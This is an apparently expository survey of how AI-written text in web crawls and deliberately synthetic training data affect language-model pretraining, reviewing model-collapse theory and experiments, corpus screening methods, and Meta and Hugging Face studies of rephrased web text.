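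University and government sites have much less AI text, but they don't publish nearly enough to replace the rest of the web. Bestvater and colleagues' samples from 2026 contained 2,240 pages from .edu and .gov sites and 41,116 from .com sites. Most .edu sites and all .gov sites are also American. It makes more sense to weight these sites heavily than to build a whole corpus from them.

### Accepting the text

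AI text may not make a model noticeably worse, which would be a reason to do nothing about it. Hugging Face tested this directly for *FineWeb*, its 2024 report on the corpus of that name. It trained 192 models with 1.8 billion parameters, two on each of 96 crawls, using 27 billion tokens for each model, and compared their benchmark scores.

Models trained on some crawls performed much worse than models trained on others, but those trained on the newest crawls did well. The newest crawls also contained far more of the words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Hugging Face concluded that the AI text did no drastic harm at this scale, but warned that much larger training runs might give different results.

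This is only mildly reassuring, because the experiment can't show whether today's crawls train worse models. The team looked for reasons why crawls differed, including leaked test questions, and found no conclusive explanation, so something else in the newer crawls could have hidden a harmful effect. There was also much less AI text to test. It appeared on about 7 percent of .com pages in early 2024, compared with 29.5 percent in August 2026.

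Developers who accept this text also depend on people to keep adding something new to the web. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios (*AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026) that models are smart because of what people put on the web without AI's help, and asked what future models would learn from if people stopped doing that. Researchers have tested a version of this worry by training models on the output of earlier models.

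### Screening a whole source at once

A builder can decide whether to include a source without classifying every page. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a whole body of text on how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models' predictability scores differ for each document. AI text tends to have a less varied vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and smaller differences between the models' scores.

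The program compares these three measurements with those of a reference sample from before AI text was common:

$$s = \sqrt{(\mathbf{f} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{\mathsf{T}}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\mathbf{f} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

**f** contains the three measurements, **μ** contains their averages in the reference sample, and Σ describes how they vary together in that sample. If the measurements were uncorrelated and differed from their averages by 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations, the score would be √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. When two measurements usually move together, the formula avoids counting the same difference twice.

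The tests were tiny and don't show that the combined score is worth using. On 36 artificial collections of 20 documents each, the combined score's rank correlation with the true share of machine-like text was 0.93, compared with 0.97 for vocabulary alone. The machine-like text consisted of repetitive templates that the researchers wrote by hand, which are much easier to spot than a chatbot's prose.

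The choice of threshold mattered more. The researchers aimed to flag 5 percent of clean collections. When they set the threshold using the same few documents that defined "normal", they flagged 21 percent of the clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic collections. When they set it using a separate set of clean documents, the rate was between 4 and 7 percent for every kind of text.

Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious text helps. They trained a small model on a collection that mixed eight invented facts with machine-like text, which made up 70 percent of the total. The model learned nearly all the facts despite the machine-like text, so there was no damage to repair. When the filter removed 75 percent of the collection, it started deleting the facts too, and the model's recall fell from 100 to 75 percent in one version and from 88 to 63 percent in the other.

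The full method would also be slow on a web corpus. Without graphics processors or other obvious speed-ups, it took at least 3,700 processor-hours per billion tokens, which works out to about 30 million for Olmo's web text. The researchers haven't yet compared it with simply running an ordinary detector on every document and averaging the results.

A builder could get much of the benefit by applying the correction formula to one source at a time. Suppose a detector flags 8 percent of a news site's current pages and 5 percent of its pages from before 2022. Taking the 5 percent as the false-alarm rate and assuming 72.5 percent sensitivity, the estimated share of AI-written pages is about 4.4 percent. With 2,000 pages from each period, sampling error alone would be about two percentage points either way. The builder can use the site's old pages to measure how often its templates and house style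 cause false alarms, which a general test set can't do. A site that started after 2022 has no such pages, so the builder would have to borrow an error rate from similar older sites.

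## The model collapse experiments and their critics

Hugging Face's experiment tested one generation of models on whatever AI text the web contained at the time. Model collapse is a worry about many generations, each trained partly on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made this worry widely known. The researchers distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

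### A small model trained on its predecessors' text

The team started with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had already pretrained, and fine-tuned it on a small set of Wikipedia articles. This cut its average perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. The team then split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, and the team fine-tuned the next model on it. The published examples go up to the ninth generation.

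In one version, the later generations trained without any of the original text. The paper gives the damage as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". It's unclear how these figures relate to the earlier 34, but a rise from 20 to 28 would be 40 percent. That is consistent with *Position*, a critical review of the field by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), which puts the final perplexity at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, and the damage was minor.

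The sample outputs look worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church builders, the first model continued with muddled sentences about churches. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Discouraging repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

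The models generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and so passes over unlikely wording. This probably made rare text disappear faster. Other choices made the test milder, since every generation continued passages from real articles and fine-tuning keeps a model fairly close to its pretrained starting point. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily show collapse in larger models without fine-tuning, but they didn't run that experiment because of its carbon emissions.

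### Why rare cases go first

A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Draw 100 numbers from it, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define a new curve. Then draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the variance calculated from them is on average 1 percent too small. After *t* generations, the expected variance is

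$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

which is about 37 percent of the original after 100 generations. The table shows what this does to cases at different distances from the centre, assuming that the variance falls exactly as expected and the centre stays put.

| Distance from the centre, in original standard deviations | At the start | After 100 generations |
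|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 0.09% |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 0.00007% |

Fairly ordinary cases become three times rarer, and the rarest become nearly 4,000 times rarer.

The theorem in *Nature* uses a corrected estimate that divides by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays constant, yet the variance of the fitted curve still goes to zero with probability 1. Both can be true because falls and rises of equal percentage don't cancel out. A variance that falls by half and then grows by half ends at 75 percent of its starting value. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds more generally that biased estimates, such as the uncorrected one, speed up collapse.

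Something similar can happen to facts. If a fact appears in one document in a million and the next model learns from a million randomly drawn documents, the chance that none of them contains it is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 37\%$$

In this simple model, no later generation can recover the fact once it is gone.

Collapse to a single outcome takes far longer. With a million samples per generation instead of 100, the bell curve's expected variance would take a million generations to fall to 37 percent of its original value. For the simple model of facts, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected time to total collapse is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the original data's entropy, a measure of its variety. At the scale of the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse begin. Schaeffer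 and colleagues acknowledge that total collapse is only the most extreme outcome, and rare facts can disappear in the first generation.

### Adding text instead of replacing it

In the model collapse calculations, each generation trains only on the newest model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Author Correction*, where they fixed a mistake in the notation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if each generation trains on the old data as well as the new.

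They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first model learns its weights from *T* genuine examples, whose outputs contain random noise. It then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. Let *w<sub>n</sub>* be the weights of the *n*-th model, and *e<sub>n</sub>* the error that the noise in the *n*-th batch would cause in a model fitted to that batch alone. If each batch replaces the last, every new error is added in full:

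$$w_n = w_{n-1} + e_n$$

If the batches accumulate, the *n* − 1 old ones together point to *w*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, and the new one points to *w*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *e<sub>n</sub>*. Fitting all of them gives the average, in which the new batch counts for one part in *n*:

$$w_n = \frac{n-1}{n}\,w_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,(w_{n-1} + e_n) = w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

The noise in each batch is independent, so the expected squared errors add up. Let *V* be the first model's expected squared error, which works out to σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) for noise with variance σ². The error of the *n*-th model is then *nV* with replacement, but with accumulation it is

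$$V\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,V \approx 1.64\,V$$

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the team considered a third case, in which the newest model writes a dataset *n* times as large as the original, which still replaces the old data. The terms are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows slowly but without limit. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

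| Generation | Replaced | Replaced by a larger set | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* also concludes that, without the old data, the error stays finite only if the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the generation number. In its simulations of a bell curve fitted to accumulated data, the curve still drifts from the original, but less. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), strengthens such results so that they hold for almost every run, not just on average. In its simplified settings, too, collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data remains.

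### Language models trained from scratch

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each generation of models produced a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. The table shows the loss on held-out stories.

| Parameters | First generation | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data accumulated |
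|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

With replacement, the smallest model's loss reached 2.91 by the tenth generation, so its perplexity tripled from about 6 to 18. When a larger synthetic set replaced the old data, the model's loss in the fourth generation was 2.18, between the other two results, as the linear theory predicts.

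The team also tried a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose probable tokens more often. With replacement, the loss rose to 5.82 by the fourth generation and 9.85 by the tenth. This supports the suspicion that beam search worsened the results in *Nature*. With accumulation, the lower temperature did no harm, and the loss was 1.75 in the fourth generation.

The models trained on accumulated data also trained for longer, so their lower loss doesn't mean that the synthetic stories contained much new information. In a side experiment on a fifth of the stories, one pass over the original stories gave a loss of 2.56, and one pass over those stories plus three synthetic batches gave 2.28. Three passes over the original stories alone gave 1.99, so repeating the original data worked better than adding synthetic data, even with less total training.

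GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "original" stories aren't human writing either. They use simple language and probably contain few rare facts for a model to forget. The average loss could also hide such forgetting. In a test with face images, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

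### How a small share can stop improvement

Accumulation keeps the error from growing, but developers also expect a larger corpus to produce a better model. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single model trained on a mixture of genuine and synthetic examples. They also used linear regression, but their synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong relationship between inputs and output. With *n* examples in total, of which a share *p* is synthetic, the error is approximately

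$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

Here *c*² measures how far the synthetic relationship is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If the true slope of a line is 2 and 10 percent of the data consists of synthetic examples with a slope of 3, the fitted slope approaches 2.1, not 2, as the sample grows.

According to the paper's abstract, collapse can occur with as little as one synthetic example in 1,000. That is true in the sense that improvement eventually stops, but the formula shows that this may matter very little. If *c*² and σ² are both 1, that share puts the floor at one millionth, which becomes the larger part of the error only when there are more than a million examples for each input. With a 10 percent share, the threshold is only 100 examples for each input.

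The result holds only if the synthetic share stays fixed as the corpus grows and the mismatch never shrinks. The linear model must also fit one relationship to all the data and can't tell the two sources apart. A language model is less restricted, so it might learn that a product page in a chatbot's style continues differently from an old forum post, and keep the two patterns partly separate.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested mixtures on a language model with 124 million parameters and another set of machine-written children's stories. Even when only a moderate share of the data was synthetic, loss fell more slowly as the training data grew. They expected the loss curves to eventually flatten or become much less steep but did not observe a plateau, so the evidence from language models is weaker than the theorem. When they trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better below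 10 billion tokens and worse above 30 billion.

They also examined a remedy in which the model repeatedly relabels the synthetic data while training on it together with genuine data. This restored the normal rate of improvement, but the results were always worse than those from training on the genuine data alone. The method also requires builders to know which data is genuine, in which case they could drop the rest.

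### Eight meanings of one term

Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. They also forecast what will happen to future models pretrained on web data, though not under every definition.

| Meaning of "model collapse" | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
| Average error rises at all | No separate forecast |
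| Average error grows without limit | Will not happen |
| Variety falls towards zero | No separate forecast |
| The way error falls with more data changes | May happen |
| Whole types of example disappear or blur together | Will happen, to an unknown extent |
| Rare cases disappear | Will happen, to an unknown extent |
| Models invent content unlike anything in the real data | No separate forecast |

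Some of the disputes are only about what counts as collapse. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

Whether the accumulation theorem shows collapse also depends on the definition. In the theorem, error rises by up to 64 percent, which is collapse if any increase counts. The error has a limit, so there is no collapse if only unlimited growth counts. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines collapse as a change in how performance improves with scale. By that definition there is collapse, because the error never falls below the first model's, however many synthetic batches are added.

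Definitions can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues define collapse by the loss of rare cases and of resemblance to the original. They prove that, for bell curves, the distance from the original grows without limit, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it grows because the centre of the curve drifts, not because the variance shrinks.

The forecasts involve judgement because Schaeffer and colleagues gave more weight to studies whose conditions they considered realistic. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also co-wrote the accumulation study, which does well by that standard. Clearer definitions would still leave open how much rare material future models will lose, which matters more to a corpus builder than whether that loss counts as model collapse.

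### When keeping the old data is enough

Language models are far from linear, so it matters whether the accumulation result extends beyond linear models. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. Pretraining does roughly this by minimising the average loss.

In their setting, the first model trains on *n* genuine examples. Every model then adds *n* examples of its own to the pool, and the next model trains on the whole pool. They prove that after *T* generations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

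$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta^{*} \rVert \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{n}}$$

where θ<sub>*T*</sub> contains the model's *d* parameters, θ\* contains the true ones and *C* is a constant. The number of generations doesn't appear on the right-hand side. It affects only how large *n* must be for the guarantee to hold, and *n* needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of *T*. The models therefore stay close to the truth even as the genuine share of the data shrinks towards zero.

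The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters describes reality exactly. The probabilities must also change smoothly with the parameters, and every model near the truth must give nonzero probability to the same outcomes. The data must contain information about every parameter, so that any small change to the parameters noticeably changes the predictions. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy these assumptions, at least approximately. The last assumption seems doubtful for large language models, because many changes to their parameters probably make almost no difference to the output.

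They also show that keeping the old data doesn't always prevent collapse. For any sample size, they construct a family of models in which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even though half of its training data is genuine. These families are artificial, and nobody has shown that language models behave like them, but they disprove the claim that accumulating data prevents collapse for every model.

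### Filtering through a verifier

Developers often filter synthetic text before they train on it, for example by having another model reject bad answers. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of such a verifier over many generations, including when each model trains only on filtered output from the previous one.

In their linear model, the verifier has its own estimate θ<sub>*c*</sub> of the true parameters. It accepts an example with inputs *x* and output *y* if

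$$|y - x^{\mathsf{T}}\theta_c| \le r\lVert x \rVert + \sigma_c$$

The radius *r* sets how strict the verifier is, and σ<sub>*c*</sub> allows for noise. The verifier outputs only yes-or-no decisions, but these carry information about its underlying estimate. Removing examples far from the verifier's predictions reduces random error and pulls the next model towards θ<sub>*c*</sub>.

The pull helps at first if the verifier's estimate is more accurate than the model's. In the long run, however, the model converges to the verifier's estimate instead of the truth. Suppose the true slope of a line is 2, the first model's estimate is 1.5 and the verifier's is 2.2. As the model's estimate moves towards 2.2, its error shrinks from 0.5 to nearly zero and then grows to 0.2. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not the value it converges to.

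Yi and colleagues tested the idea on an image generator that started with 500 pictures of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own output, filtered by a verifier, it produced digits that looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Without the filter, its output degenerated. The verifier added knowledge that the 500 pictures lacked. The researchers report that experiments with a 135-million-parameter language model on a summarisation task also fit their theory.

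For a pretraining corpus, the quality classifier is the nearest thing to a verifier. If the theory carries over, filtering AI text with one for many generations would pull models towards whatever the classifier scores highly, including factual errors. The theory assumes that each model trains only on synthetic data, so new human text would counteract the pull. Filtering may also reduce variety, even if the verifier judges quality correctly. Yi and colleagues cite earlier work by Ferbach and colleagues, which found that always selecting the highest-scoring outputs eventually leaves only the kinds of output that score best.

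### Strong skills gain and weak ones fade

Averages can hide losses in particular skills as well as in rare facts. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied post-training in which a model's own questions accumulate alongside the original training examples and a stronger outside model checks the answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this data and used its answers to school mathematics problems to estimate its ability in separate skills. The model improved on problems about data and money, where it was already good, and got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak.

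One likely cause is that a model generating its own exercises produces more of the kind it can already do. Luo and colleagues countered this by generating questions about skills the model had failed at, then keeping those on which its sampled answers disagreed moderately. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four tests rose from 71.1 to 72.9, compared with 71.9 after training on human data and 71.5 with a standard method of generating questions. The gains are small, and some may come from the outside model's answers.

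This evidence comes from post-training on deliberately generated exercises, so it may not apply to AI text in a web crawl. Still, it gives builders a reason to check scores by subject before concluding from a stable average that synthetic text did no harm.

### Which assumptions fit real corpora

Total replacement is the least realistic assumption, because developers don't delete the old web when they release a model. But ordinary curation can replace some text. If a site owner has a chatbot polish an article, a deduplication rule like Olmo's, which prefers the latest copy, may keep the edited version and drop the original. A builder who uses only recent crawls to stay current comes closer to total replacement.

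Full accumulation isn't quite realistic either, because it assumes that every model trains on all the data collected so far. Olmo 3, for example, trained on only part of its cleaned web text. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a middle case where data accumulates but each model trains on a sample of it. They report that the error seems to stabilise, though nobody had proved this when they wrote. Their case also doesn't cover samples chosen by a quality classifier, which may favour AI text.

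In other ways, conditions on the web are more favorable than in the experiments. People keep adding new writing, whereas the accumulation theorems assume that only synthetic data is added after the first generation. People also often give models facts to include and correct the results, which brings in information from outside the training loop, as the verifiers did in the experiments where they helped. AI text on the web also comes from many models, but those models learned from much of the same web text, so they may share mistakes that mixing their output won't cancel out.

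The assumption that the synthetic share never vanishes fits the web well, where AI text is still spreading. It's much less clear whether the mismatch stays constant. Better models should make fewer factual errors, but they could still share a tendency toward typical wording and common examples.

The evidence is also limited in scale. The largest language model that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained over several generations had 126 million parameters. Dohmatob and colleagues went up to 204 million but used only one round of synthetic data. Meta has tested synthetic mixtures in larger training runs, but also for only one generation.

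Builders can keep the conditions favourable without waiting for larger experiments. They can treat crawls from before late 2022 as a separate source with its own weight, so that the volume of newer text doesn't shrink their share of the mixture. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading labs have already collected such text. Builders can also hold out some old human-written pages on obscure subjects and test models trained on each candidate mixture on them, because a model could get much worse on this material with almost no change in its average loss.

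## What deliberately synthetic data adds

Developers who deliberately generate training text usually do so to improve the next training run. They choose which model writes the text, what instructions it gets and how much of the training mixture is synthetic, so researchers can test each choice separately. Large studies at Meta and Hugging Face did this, and both found that adding rephrased text to web text helps. Their results differ on how much to add and on whether rephrased text works without web text.

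### Textbooks, paraphrases and rewritten drafts

Starting in 2023, Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on synthetic textbook-style text generated from thousands of carefully chosen topics. The Phi-4 Technical Report, which covers a later version, credits such text with improving reasoning but acknowledges weak factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts.

WRAP, a method that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, uses a model to paraphrase existing web pages, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. The new model then trains on both the originals and the paraphrases. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC applied this to trillions of tokens, with different instructions for good and poor pages.

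*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a method called REWIRE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters treats each page as a rough draft, infers its purpose and writes an improved version, which may include facts the page lacked. About 82 percent of the documents REWIRE added to the corpus came from pages that a quality filter would have discarded. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes an unreleased dataset from the data company DatologyAI. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher on average when trained on it than when trained on Nemotron's synthetic text.

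Niklaus and colleagues report that the developers of Phi-4, Nemotron 3, Qwen3 and Trinity Large used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. That can still be a small share of the corpus. For example, 500 billion tokens would be 1.4 percent of Qwen3's 36 trillion. Olmo 3's main mixture contains no deliberately synthetic source. Half of its midtraining data is synthetic, but that half is about 1 percent of all its training text.

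### A thousand models at Meta

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl, from which a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced three kinds of synthetic text: Wikipedia-style articles, lists of questions and answers, and new textbooks. For each textbook, such as one on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, the model drew up a ten-chapter outline from a web page and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone.

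The researchers compared each kind of synthetic text alone, web text alone, and mixtures with one third or two thirds synthetic text. They measured loss on 15 collections of mostly human-written text, such as books, court opinions and research papers.

Rephrased text alone did no better than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone did clearly worse. Mixing either kind of synthetic text with web text worked better than using it alone. Mixtures with one third and two thirds rephrased text did about equally well. With textbooks, the one-third mixture overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but the two-thirds mixture stayed behind.

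The headline result is that one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone, at larger data budgets. The paper's main text doesn't show how the researchers calculated this, but they fitted curves of the form

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is a floor that no amount of data gets below. Suppose β is 0.3 and two mixtures have the same floor. Ten times as much text then halves the part of the loss above the floor, since 10<sup>0.3</sup> is about 2. A mixture that halves this part at a given budget is therefore "ten times faster", and one that cuts it by 38 percent is five times faster. If the mixture also has a lower floor, the multiple grows with the budget.

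The curves deserve some caution. They were fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4 percent. That is impressive, but it tests only a doubling, and the researchers then extended the curves to 8 trillion. The fits also gave a lower loss floor for textbooks alone than for web text alone, although textbooks did notably worse in the actual runs.

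The baseline matters more. Kang and colleagues liken rephrasing into clean English to an aggressive quality filter, and their web text had no such filter. A team that already filters its web text should expect a smaller speed-up.

In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 percent. This figure is approximate because the search included 20 and 50 percent but nothing in between.

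### Why rephrasing helps without new facts

A model doesn't learn everything in a text from one training pass, so also training on a paraphrase can help it learn more of what the original contains. The paraphrase adds no new facts unless the generator introduces some.

One reason is that variety makes repetition more useful. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested this on models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters, given a tenth of the text usually recommended for their size. Rephrased and reformatted versions of that text provided 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition. With these versions, the two larger models beat models trained on an equivalent amount of fresh web text. Fresh text avoids repetition too, so the rewriting must also have made the text better to learn from.

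The form of a text also affects which predictions the model learns to make. The hobbyist's bicycle guide might mention in passing that a 50-tooth chainring and a 25-tooth sprocket give a ratio of 2. In a question-and-answer version, the ratio is the answer to a question, so the model has to predict "2" directly from that question. Factual questions from users and benchmarks take much the same form.

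A third possibility is that the generator passes on its own knowledge, since it has usually trained on far more text than the student. This probably contributes to REWIRE's gains, but rephrasing can work without it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), models with 3 and 8 billion parameters answered questions about a small collection of documents better after training on paraphrases written by generators of their own size. Smaller models didn't benefit, and making the generator more capable eventually stopped helping.

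### Which formats worked at Hugging Face

Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens to compare instructions, generators and sources. In most experiments, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased and half original. Both halves came from the pages in FineWeb that a classifier had rated most educational. The table shows the trained models' average scores on 12 benchmarks, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model as the generator. The team designed the first four formats.

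| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Half mathematical word problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Half tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Half lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Half step-by-step tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half varied questions and answers (Nemotron-CC) | 14.58 |
| Half continuations of the page (BeyondWeb) | 13.73 |
| Half improved drafts (REWIRE) | 13.72 |
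| Half Wikipedia-style paraphrases (Nemotron-CC) | 13.14 |
| Half summaries (BeyondWeb) | 13.01 |
| Half extracted knowledge (Nemotron-CC) | 11.81 |
| DCLM web text only | 13.77 |
| Educational FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |

The team used DCLM as its main baseline because it was the best existing dataset they tested, and most of the earlier instructions did not beat it. But the rephrased text and the text mixed with it came from FineWeb, so the last row is a better baseline for measuring what rephrasing added, and nearly every format beat it. Rephrasing may add less when the original web text is better. Turning DCLM pages into tutorials and mixing them with DCLM text gave a score of 13.69, slightly below DCLM alone.

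Much of the gain also comes from one reading test, SQuAD v2, where the word problems raised the score from DCLM's 42.6 to 53.8. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, that increase accounts for about 0.94 of the 1.54 points by which the word problems beat DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do better partly because its training text resembles the tests.

An experiment that varied the share of synthetic text supports the same conclusion. It used a better generator, and the average score rose from 11.8 with FineWeb pages alone to 15.1 with no more than 10 percent synthetic text. The score peaked at 16.8 with 60 to 80 percent. Two thirds of the improvement therefore came from making the first tenth of the data synthetic, as one would expect if the model was largely learning a format.

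The researchers also report that their formats scored below DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. Most of this gap seems to come from the web half of the mixture. The educational FineWeb pages alone scored 7.5 on HellaSwag, about the same as the four mixtures, while DCLM scored 9.3. But removing the web half lowered the HellaSwag scores further, to between 6.1 and 7.0.

The team generated its final dataset, FinePhrase, in all four formats using SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Producing the 486 billion tokens took about 14,700 H100 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 352,000 for REWIRE's 400 billion. The best part of FinePhrase, the tables, scored 17.18 when mixed with web text.

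### How large the generator needs to be

The two studies agree that the largest generators aren't worth their cost, but they place the threshold differently. Kang and colleagues compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than the smallest one, and the largest was no better, or slightly worse for Wikipedia-style articles. Niklaus and colleagues put the threshold at about 1 billion. These are their scores for word problems written by Gemma models of five sizes:

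| Size of the trained model | Generator: 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

Larger generators have an advantage that the average scores don't show. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose steadily from 10.6 with the smallest generator to 14.3 with the largest. The average didn't rise with it because the SQuAD score fell from 53.8 with the 1-billion-parameter generator to 42.1 with the largest. A builder who cares about mathematics might therefore reasonably choose a larger generator.

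The effect of generator size also depends on the instruction. The 12-billion-parameter generator beat the 1-billion one when asked to continue a page (14.79 to 13.73) but lost when asked to summarize (11.54 to 13.02). With REWIRE's instruction, which has many steps, the 4-billion-parameter generator did best.

This contradicts REWIRE less than Niklaus and colleagues suggest. Nguyen and colleagues chose a 70-billion-parameter generator because their method relies on the model's knowledge and reasoning, and their main experiments didn't include a smaller one. They also gave it worse pages than Niklaus and colleagues did and kept only the best tenth of its output. A small generator may be enough to turn a good page into a table but not to fill the gaps in a bad one.

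### Where the results conflict

The studies disagree more sharply about whether synthetic text works alone and how much of it to use.

| | Kang and colleagues | Niklaus and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Educational FineWeb pages | Best tenth of DCLM's pool |
| Measure | Loss on mostly human-written text | 12 benchmarks | 22 benchmarks |
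| Synthetic text alone, against that natural text | No better, or worse | Better in all four new formats | Worse |
| Best synthetic share | About 30% | 60–80% | 40% beat an even split |
| Longest training run | 200 billion tokens | 21 billion | 276 billion |

The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference in results. Loss on human text measures how well a model predicts what people actually write, so a model that has seen only tidy paraphrases will do worse on it. Benchmarks consist of questions, so they favour training text that contains questions. REWIRE's output is mostly ordinary prose, which may be why it did worse than web text when used alone, even on benchmarks. But format can't be the whole explanation, because in *RePro* (2025) a model trained only on the best rephrased text beat one trained only on the best web text, and combining the two was better still.

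The Hugging Face results are the hardest to extrapolate because every run used 21 billion tokens, about 1/280 the length of Olmo 3's pretraining. The team checked its main result with several random seeds and models of up to 6.2 billion parameters. The gain from adding tables stayed at about 5 points, so it wasn't luck and doesn't quickly fade as models grow. The team didn't test longer training, where the gain could shrink. A model that trains on trillions of tokens of web text will see plenty of questions and tables anyway, so it may benefit less from a head start in learning those formats.

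Evidence is mixed on whether synthetic data helps more in larger runs. REWIRE's advantage over web text alone grew from 1.0 points at 1 billion parameters to 2.5 at 7 billion, but training length also increased. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic data less well than smaller ones.

Supply is another problem that short runs don't reveal. Filling 60 percent of a 6-trillion-token run would take 3.6 trillion synthetic tokens, which is more than seven passes over FinePhrase. Since FinePhrase contains rewrites of its pages in four formats, the model could train on versions of the same page about 30 times. Nobody has measured how well this kind of repetition works at that scale.

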